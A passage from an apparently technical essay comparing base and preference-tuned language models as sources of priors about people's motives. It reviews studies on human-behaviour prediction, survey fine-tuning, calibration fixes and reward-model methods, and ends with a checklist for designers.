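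"Normative" has two meanings in this account. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, while the answer that raters would find fair and cooperative is for neither to do so. Being closer to equilibrium is evidence that tuned models predict more calculating behaviour, but not that they predict kinder behaviour.

Even without a bias toward how people ought to behave, tuned models could lose ground after round one by giving too little weight to the game's history, which is available from the second round on. Sorensen and colleagues found that tuned models make poorer use of examples of a particular person's answers, and a game's history is the same kind of evidence. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play matters. One could test the two explanations by giving models long histories in which people behave exactly as the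 textbook recommends. Tuned models should do well there if normative bias explains the change, but not if neglect of history does.

The comparison has other limits. All the human players faced language models, though they weren't told this for certain. The researchers could test only open-weight models, because developers of closed models don't release the base versions. They also excluded a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3 with human choices. That left 235 of a possible 480 comparisons in the multi-round games. The base models' advantage held at other thresholds, but the negotiation result is based on only 26 pairs. The comparisons also aren't independent, because 97 of the 235 involve models from one family, Qwen.

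The choice of correlation as the measure matters most when a model's probabilities are used as a prior. Correlation shows whether a model gives higher probabilities where people accepted more often, but not whether those probabilities are accurate. A model that gives acceptance a probability of 0.51 whenever people accept and 0.49 whenever they refuse has a perfect correlation, but it would hardly change an assistant's estimate of anything. This may also explain how tuned models could do better than base models on one-shot games when measured by token probability, even though the same kind of measurement gave them such poor SimBench scores. They may order the cases correctly while assigning probabilities that are far too extreme.

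### Newer models and a wider range of experiments

The most extensive test so far favors the base models by a small margin. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants in a dataset called Psych-201. Each transcript contains the instructions and one participant's responses in order. The researchers measured the probability that a model assigned to each response, so they evaluated base and post-trained models in the same way.

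Post-training lowered the fit to human responses in nearly every direct comparison. The average effect, measured in standard deviations, was 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so these are slight but consistent losses. They have grown in newer models, as the results for instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen family show:

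| Generation | Average loss from tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Qwen's base models improved over the same generations, so the growing gap doesn't come from worse pretraining.

Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. If tuning only made a model surer of the answer it already favoured, the model would pick the right response as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that tuned models picked it less often. Spreading out a tuned model's answers is therefore less likely to be enough to repair its prior. But many of the experiments have little to do with values. In one, people decided whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The losses were largest in tests of language and reasoning.

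Binz and colleagues also tried adding personal details to the prompt, such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. This barely changed the fit of either base or tuned models (by −0.02 to 0.02), possibly because a transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which could make details like age redundant. This suggests that a list of Mara's past choices would be more useful to an assistant than a description of her, though the study didn't compare the two directly.

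Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, argue that some loss is built into preference tuning. In the formula for tuned models, the starting probability π₀(y) is multiplied by exp(β × r(y)). If people themselves give answer y with probability p(y), the tuned model matches them only when

r(y) = (1/β) × log(p(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

To match human answers, the reward must correct exactly the starting model's errors. Suppose 80% of people would give the "parents" answer and the starting model gives it 55% of the time. The odds of that answer then have to rise by a factor of about 3.3. At β = 10, this happens only if 53% of raters prefer it, and raters who compare two answers don't know what the model's errors are. If the starting model already matches people's answers, any overall preference among raters makes the match worse.

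Yuan and colleagues checked whether real preferences meet the condition. In three public datasets, raters' choices agreed only weakly with the direction that would make a model more like people, and when the answers had similar lengths, the agreement fell to chance or reversed. They also trained models on answers that people had written online, giving extra weight to the ones other people had voted for. These models predicted unseen human answers less well than models trained with equal weights. Favouring unpopular answers or assigning the weights at random had the same effect, so the damage came from weighting the answers unequally. These experiments concern how people write replies to questions, so they show how preference tuning could distort a prior about motives but don't measure how much it does.

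### What is right, what people do and what the model would choose

A designer who has only a post-trained model can at least avoid asking it the wrong question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses an offence, and varies how serious the offence is and how close the witness is to the offender, from strangers to family. The study asked six post-trained models three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it?

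The models nearly always answered that reporting was right and that they would report, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the offender was a friend or relative. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary, then predicted that loyalty would keep people from doing so.

For Mara, the corresponding questions are whether it is right to put one's parents first, whether people in her position do, and whether the model would. Only the second is about a population share. A designer who told the model to play a respondent, instead of asking it the second question, might get something close to an answer to the first and mistake a moral judgement for a belief about how common a motive is.

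The study doesn't establish that the predictions about people are accurate. Four people assessed 80 of the cases, but they judged whether each offence *should* be reported, not whether people do report it. The study also included no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the gap. Four post-trained versions of Olmo gave inconsistent results, and one predicted reporting more often (75%) than it judged reporting right (58%). In the games, tuned models still did worse than base models when the prompt told them to predict human behaviour. Asking a model what people do is the right question for estimating behaviour, but the answer may still be inaccurate.

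### From predicting choices to estimating values

Predicting what people do is also a different task from estimating what they value. A model's forecast of behaviour combines two terms of Bayes' rule:

P(behaviour) = Σ P(behaviour | values) × P(values)

where the sum runs over the possible accounts of a person's values. Human data test the left side, and errors in the two terms on the right can cancel out. Consider two invented models that predict whether someone like Mara will accept a demanding job near her parents:

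| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of "parents first" | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Chance of accepting if parents come first | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Chance of accepting if ease comes first | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Predicted share who accept | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Probability of "parents first" after she accepts | 0.82 | 0.96 |

If 44% of people accept such jobs, both models get a perfect score, but an assistant would still reach different conclusions about Mara depending on which model it used.

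The game results are mostly evidence about P(behaviour | values), because the experimenter sets the payoffs and the uncertainty is mainly about how people pursue them. They give some reason to prefer a base model for judging how someone with known aims would act in repeated dealings with another person. They are much weaker evidence of how common those aims are. Even a game doesn't fully separate people's aims from how they pursue them, because a player who rejects a low offer may care about fairness or may expect a better offer next round.

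SimBench's attitude surveys come closer to P(values), since they ask people what they think and care about. But answering a survey is behaviour too. Suppose 60% of people put their parents first and all of them say so, while a quarter of the others claim to because it sounds better. The survey result will be 70%. A model that matched the survey perfectly would score 100 on SimBench but give Mara a prior of 0.70 instead of 0.60.

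Several choices from each person are more informative than one. In the table, the two models make the same prediction for a single offer, but Model 1 predicts that 23% of people would accept two such offers in a row, while Model 2 predicts 20%. With enough people and repeated choices, this kind of data can show which combination of prior and likelihood fits better. Psych-201 contains sequences of choices by the same people, so the base models' small advantage there is weak evidence that they also capture differences between people better.

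However often people refuse to move, deciding whether they value their ease or are held back by fear still requires a normative assumption.

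## Correcting or combining the two kinds of model

Human data can correct a model's estimates of how common different answers are, but they can't supply that assumption. Compared with people, base models tend to spread probability too evenly across answers, and tuned models tend to put too much on one answer. A designer can adjust the answers, average the weights of the two versions, train one version further on human data, or combine the two estimates.

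### Spreading out a tuned model's answers

The cheapest correction is temperature scaling, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and divides by the new total. With two options,

corrected odds = odds^(1/τ)

A temperature τ of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. If a tuned model gives "parents" a probability of 0.90, the odds are 9 to 1, and τ = 2 reduces them to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The designer chooses τ by trying different values on survey questions and comparing the results with people's answers.

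Studies of this kind usually measure the match by Wasserstein distance, which suits options with a natural order, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely". If F(i) is the share of answers at option i or earlier, then

W = Σ |F(i) for people − F(i) for the model|

Moving 10% of the answers one option away from where people put them gives a distance of 0.10, and moving them two options away gives 0.20. With only two options, the formula gives the total variation distance.

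In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tried temperature scaling on a small post-trained Llama model with 1,506 OpinionQA questions. A single temperature for all questions reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question reduced it to 0.11. This can't be done for a new question because it requires already knowing people's answers, but it shows roughly how much temperature alone can achieve. Most of the remaining distance presumably comes from options that the model ranks in the wrong order, since changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking.

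A single temperature also can't make a model more certain on some questions than on others. On two questions where people split 60/40 and 92/8, the 95/5 model from earlier has an average distance of 0.19 from people. Any temperature that moves its answer to between 60% and 92% lowers that average only to 0.16, because the model still gives the same answer to both questions.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that takes more work, because it fine-tunes the post-trained model further. The paper reports much better calibration with no loss of performance. But its theory depends on whether a model's accuracy exceeds a threshold, so it fits questions with right answers better than questions on which people split 60/40.

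### Averaging the weights

A designer who has both versions can average their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *EpiCaR* (2026) gives the formula:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × tuned weights

Merging gives the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. It needs no further training, so trying several values of λ takes little compute. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that merging recovered much of the calibration that post-training had removed. Some merged models were also more accurate than either parent model.

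Accuracy can again be measured only on questions with right answers, so these results don't show that a merged model gives better population shares. A designer would have to choose λ using some survey questions and check it on others. The merged model's estimate for Mara may not be the average of the two original models' estimates, because a model's answers don't change in proportion to its weights.

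### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Surveys can serve as training data as well as a test. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, assembled 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups such as Southerners, women and Republicans. That gave about 70,000 pairs of a group and a question. For each pair, training goes as follows:

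1. The prompt names the group and asks the question, with a letter for each option.
2. The model's probabilities for the letters serve as its predicted distribution.
3. The loss compares the prediction with the group's real answers:

   loss = Σ p(answer among people) × log(p(answer among people) / p(answer in the model))

4. Training reduces the loss by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone (a method called LoRA).

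This loss is the pretraining loss with people's answers in place of words in a text, apart from a term that the model can't affect. The best prediction is therefore still the true share, which is the property that made base models attractive, but the shares now come from surveys instead of text. If a group splits 60/40, a prediction of 50/50 has a loss of 0.02 and a prediction of 95/5 has a loss of 0.56.

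Training needs to target the full distribution of people's answers. When Suh and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on only the most popular answer to each question, the average distance between its answer distribution and people's barely fell, from 0.173 to 0.163. Training on the full distributions reduced it to 0.106.

They tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions that they had kept out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. These are the average Wasserstein distances for the two versions of Llama 2 7B:

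| Model | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |

A uniform guess scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. The best realistic score is about 0.03, the amount the survey's results typically change when researchers redraw the sample from the same respondents. Before training, the base model was therefore barely better than a uniform guess, and the chat model was far worse. After training, both were much better than a uniform guess, but their scores were still more than three times the best realistic score.

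Larger models start closer to people and also gain. Llama 3 70B went from 0.138 to 0.094 on OpinionQA.

### Was the information lost or only hidden?

On OpinionQA, the gap between the chat and base versions shrank from 0.135 to 0.003. If preference tuning had erased what the model knew about people's opinions, the chat version would probably have stayed well behind. Suh and colleagues report that the chat version's large initial error came from putting most of its probability on a single letter, such as "A". That is a fault in how the model turns information into an answer, and averaging its answers over different orderings of the options might have removed part of it without any training.

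But fine-tuning also teaches the models new things. The test questions were new, so neither version could have memorized the answers, but both could have learned how conservatives or college graduates tend to answer surveys. Two models that learned this from the same data would score similarly even if one had forgotten a good deal beforehand.

The General Social Survey results are less favourable to the chat model, which remained 0.027 behind. Some information may have been lost, or the chat model's earlier response patterns may return when questions look less like the ones it trained on. A useful experiment would train both versions on enough examples to teach the answer format but too few to teach much about the groups. If the chat version still matched the base version, that would be better evidence that the information was already in the chat model.

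### How far the gains carry

A fine-tuned model is useful for questions and groups that no survey has covered, so its value depends on how well the training generalizes.

The results for new groups are encouraging. Suh and colleagues found that training closed an average of 47% of the gap between the untrained base model and a redrawn sample for the 22 groups in the training data. It closed 45% for age groups, although none of the training groups was defined by age. It closed only 30% for Orthodox Christians and 28% for people in the survey's "other" race category.

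The trained model also adjusted its predictions to the group named in the prompt. When the prompt named one education level, the predictions matched people with similar schooling better than people with very different schooling, as one would expect from the survey. The base model showed no such pattern. This adjustment matters for the individual target, because an assistant has to fit its estimate to Mara's circumstances. But Mara belongs to several groups at once, and Suh and colleagues leave open how well the method handles combinations such as religious only children.

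More training data would help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data achieved 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Extending the trend suggests that 25 times as much data would improve another model, Mistral 7B, from 0.096 to about 0.07 on OpinionQA, where lower is better.

Jo fine-tuned the small Llama model on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, which reduced its distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. The paper concludes that this beats temperature scaling. It does beat using a single temperature for all questions (0.17), but not using a separate temperature for each question (0.11), which is impractical. Jo also trained the model on one of eight topics, such as religion or politics, and tested it on the others. Results improved for nearly every combination, and the largest gains were between related topics, for example from politics to trust in institutions.

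Some of that transfer may come from the model learning to spread out its answers, which training on any survey would teach an overconfident model to do. Spreading out the answers improved the match by 0.05 on its own. Comparing each result with a temperature-scaled model would show how much the model had learned about religion or politics in particular.

Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. After training on OpinionQA's multiple-choice questions, the model did worse on most topics of a multiple-choice general knowledge test and was less confident in its answers. Jo suspects that training on the answer letters caused this. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* had the opposite effect on the knowledge test, but about a third of the model's short stories broke off early and its jokes lost their punchlines. An assistant can avoid these problems by using a separate copy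 of the model for the prior. All of Jo's experiments used a single post-trained model with one billion parameters, so they don't show whether a base model would behave the same way.

### Training a model to update

Survey fine-tuning teaches a model about groups, while Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues propose for restoring steerability, also teaches it to learn about one person from examples. Each training sequence starts with a task description, followed by several question-answer pairs in random order, all from the same source, such as one person's survey replies. Training makes one pass through the data and computes the loss only on the answers.

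The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so the loss is lowest when its probabilities match how people in general answer. For each later answer, it can also use the person's earlier ones. This trains the model to give a prior and then update it. In a fifth of the sequences, the method omits the description and leaves the first answer out of the loss, so the model has to work out the task from examples.

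Sorensen and colleagues applied this to the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 39,000 sequences, and tested the results on data from other sources. These are the losses for predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, where lower is better:

| Model | Base | Ordinary tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
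| Qwen3 14B | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |

Across all the multiple-choice tests, Spectrum Tuning lowered the base model's loss in 14 of 15 comparisons but significantly raised accuracy in only 3. The benefit was mostly in better probabilities, which are what matter in a prior. When the models had to match a whole population's answers without examples, Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. It also raised the probability the models put on valid answers from only about half to more than 90%.

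Sorensen and colleagues also started training from the ordinary tuned versions, which is relevant to a designer who can't get the base model and to whether tuning removes information or hides it. Averaged over the three families, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when training started from the base versions. The loss on multiple-choice tests stayed 8% higher than with the base versions. Because the test data came from different sources than the training data, this suggests that most of what tuned models seem to have lost can be recovered, though possibly not all of it.

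The trained models are less useful as assistants. They score about the same as base models on general tests, below ordinary tuned models, and they often ignore precise instructions such as a word limit. A designer would therefore again need a separate copy of the model for the prior. The method also inherits its sources' choices about whom to ask and what to ask.

### Setting the shares in advance

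The remedies so far repair a model after its developer has trained it. *Stance-distribution matching*, which Dierking and colleagues propose, changes preference tuning itself. The developer specifies a target share q for each perspective, and training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new answers, starting answers) − (1/η) × KL(shares of perspectives, q)

The first two terms are those of ordinary preference tuning. The third penalizes the model when the perspectives in its answers stray from the target, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger. Dierking and colleagues prove that, for an ideal model, the extra penalty changes how often each perspective appears but not the relative probabilities of the answers within a perspective. The resulting shares are

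share ∝ (share under ordinary tuning)^(1 − α) × q^α, with α = β / (β + η)

Suppose ordinary tuning at β = 4 would give "parents" a probability of 0.90, as in the earlier example, and the developer sets a target of 0.60. With η = 4, α is 0.5 and the odds become √(9 × 1.5), or about 3.7, which is a probability of 0.79. With η = 1, the probability is 0.68.

The penalty also limits how far stronger tuning can raise the probability of "parents". Without the penalty, that probability approaches 1 as β grows. With η held at 1 and a reward gap of 0.5, it approaches only 0.71.

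One language model decides which prompts raise the issue, and another rates where each answer falls on a scale between two opposing views. To avoid sampling many answers to every prompt, the method pools the ratings across prompts and compares the pooled shares with the target. Dierking and colleagues defend this as the more natural goal for an assistant, which needs to express each view at about the right rate overall. But it is a weakness in a source of priors, because a model could meet a 60/40 target overall by always answering "parents" to questions about moving house and "ease" to questions about working hours. It would then still put all its probability on one answer about Mara.

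The only evidence so far is two small experiments, in which training for reward on one cultural dimension moved the answers on another closer to their target. Nobody has yet shown that the method preserves steerability. It also has little direct use for a designer who already knows the right share for a question, because they could use that share as the prior.

### Using several reward models

Preference tuning often discards disagreement among raters before training begins, because many datasets record only the majority's choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of them. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the reward models that score one answer higher have a combined weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. If 75% of raters prefer the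 "parents" account of a refusal, three of four equally weighted reward models should score it higher.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one step by step. They train a reward model on the raters' vote shares, subtract its predictions from the real shares, train another model on the difference, and readjust the weights. The method requires votes from several raters on each comparison. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always sides with one answer, and the gains tapered off after about six models.

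That comparison leaves out a single reward model that represents the split in its scores. Under the usual formula, it can represent a 75/25 split by scoring one answer 1.1 points higher. But strong tuning on those scores makes a language model give the higher-scoring answer almost every time. With several reward models, the developer can tune one language model for each and sample from them in proportion to the reward models' weights, so the minority's answer still appears. Halpern and colleagues found that their reward models scored different answers highest among 100 samples, but they didn't tune a language model on each one.

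Vote shares also leave the raters' underlying preferences uncertain. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a family explanation of one refusal and 60% prefer a religious explanation of another. Given only those shares, anywhere from 20% to 60% of raters could prefer both. A set of reward models can therefore match every vote share and still be wrong about how values go together, which an assistant would need to know if it learned that Mara was religious.

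### A combined prior for Mara

A designer can also leave both models as they are and average their estimates. Suppose the base model gives "parents first" a probability of 0.55 and the tuned model gives it 0.90. If the designer has no reason to trust one more than the other, the combined prior is

0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.725

Suppose the assistant is considering withdrawing Mara's applications for jobs in other cities. If she puts her parents first, this saves her trouble and gains 1. If she doesn't, it costs her opportunities and loses 3. Doing nothing scores 0. With a probability p that she puts her parents first, acting has an expected value of

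p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. The tuned model therefore favours acting, and the base model and the mixture oppose it.

The assistant could ask her first and act only if her answer makes acting worthwhile. This table shows the expected value of each choice, before subtracting the cost of bothering her. In the last column, her answer is right three times in four whichever motive she has:

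| Prior | Act now | Ask, if she always answers correctly | Ask, if she is right three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0.55) | −0.80 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Mixture (0.725) | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Tuned (0.90) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If Mara's answer is reliable, asking is the best choice under every prior, provided that it reduces the payoff by less than 0.30. This holds even though the two models disagree about what to do without asking. If her answer is less reliable, asking has no value under the tuned model's prior, because even the answer "ease" would lower that model's probability only to 0.75. An overconfident prior can therefore lead an assistant to skip the question that would have revealed its mistake. Under the mixture, which is close to the threshold, the same question has a value of 0.34.

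The result also depends on how the designer averages. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives odds of √(1.22 × 9), or 3.3, which is a probability of 0.77, just high enough to act. Preference tuning would have produced the same probability at β = 2 instead of β = 4, so this method amounts to undoing half of the tuning. That makes sense only if about half of the raters' influence reflects what people value, which there is little reason to assume. Averaging the probabilities suits a designer who thinks that one of the models is about right but doesn't know which.

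The equal weights are a starting point, and a small survey with honest answers would do more to improve them than arguing about which training method to trust. Suppose the designer asks ten people who refused similar offers, and six truthfully say they put their parents first. That result is about 21 times as probable under the base model's 0.55 as under the tuned model's 0.90. By Bayes' rule, the base model's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.96, and the combined prior falls to 0.57.

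### Whose answers to copy

Each of these remedies needs human opinions as a target, so someone has to choose whose opinions to use. Suh and colleagues use American adults and give each of the 22 groups the same number of training examples, although women make up 55% of one survey wave and Hindus 0.9%. Pairwise calibration reproduces the opinions of whoever rated the answers. Stance-distribution matching leaves the choice of target entirely to the developer.

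The choice of group can change what an assistant does. Suppose 60% of all adults put their parents first, but 80% of those who live near their parents do. Under the payoffs above, an assistant that used the narrower group would withdraw Mara's applications, and one that used all adults would not. Better fine-tuning would make a model match either figure more closely, but it can't determine which group should represent her. Surveys also don't provide a target for what Mara would endorse on reflection, since they record what people say now.

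### A checklist for choosing a prior

1. Decide whether the prior should represent a population, Mara herself or her values on reflection. Name the population, and state any contested normative assumption openly.

2. Look for human data on the question. If a good survey covers it, use the survey's figure as the prior and a model only to adjust it for details about Mara.

3. Find out which versions of the model are available. If the developer has released both, ask both the same questions in plain text, average over option orders and paraphrases, and check how much probability falls on the options. Use a base checkpoint from before mid-training if there is one.

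4. If the developer has released only the tuned model's weights, fine-tune a separate copy on human answers, since Spectrum Tuning worked nearly as well from tuned versions as from base ones. If the model is available only through an API, ask it what percentage of a named population would choose each option, and use survey questions to find a temperature that corrects its confidence. An open base model from another developer can provide a second estimate. It can't show what tuning did to the closed model.

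5. Test each candidate on survey questions that played no part in training or choosing it. It should beat a uniform guess, and it should be more certain where people agree more. Include lopsided questions, unflattering motives and groups like Mara's.

6. Check how the estimate changes with evidence. A past choice of Mara's should change the odds by about the right factor, and her stated opinion should have the same effect whether she or a stranger asks the question. Keep her own account out of the prompt if the assistant will apply Bayes' rule to it later.

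7. Choose a remedy for the fault that the tests reveal. Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence, survey fine-tuning can correct the shares, and Spectrum Tuning can improve the response to evidence. Repeat the tests afterwards, and after every update to a commercial model.

8. If more than one candidate passes, combine them, with weights based on how well each predicts people's answers. Leave some probability on every motive that people plausibly have.

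9. Work out how high the probability must be before the assistant acts, taking into account the cost of being wrong. If the candidates fall on different sides of that threshold, ask Mara.
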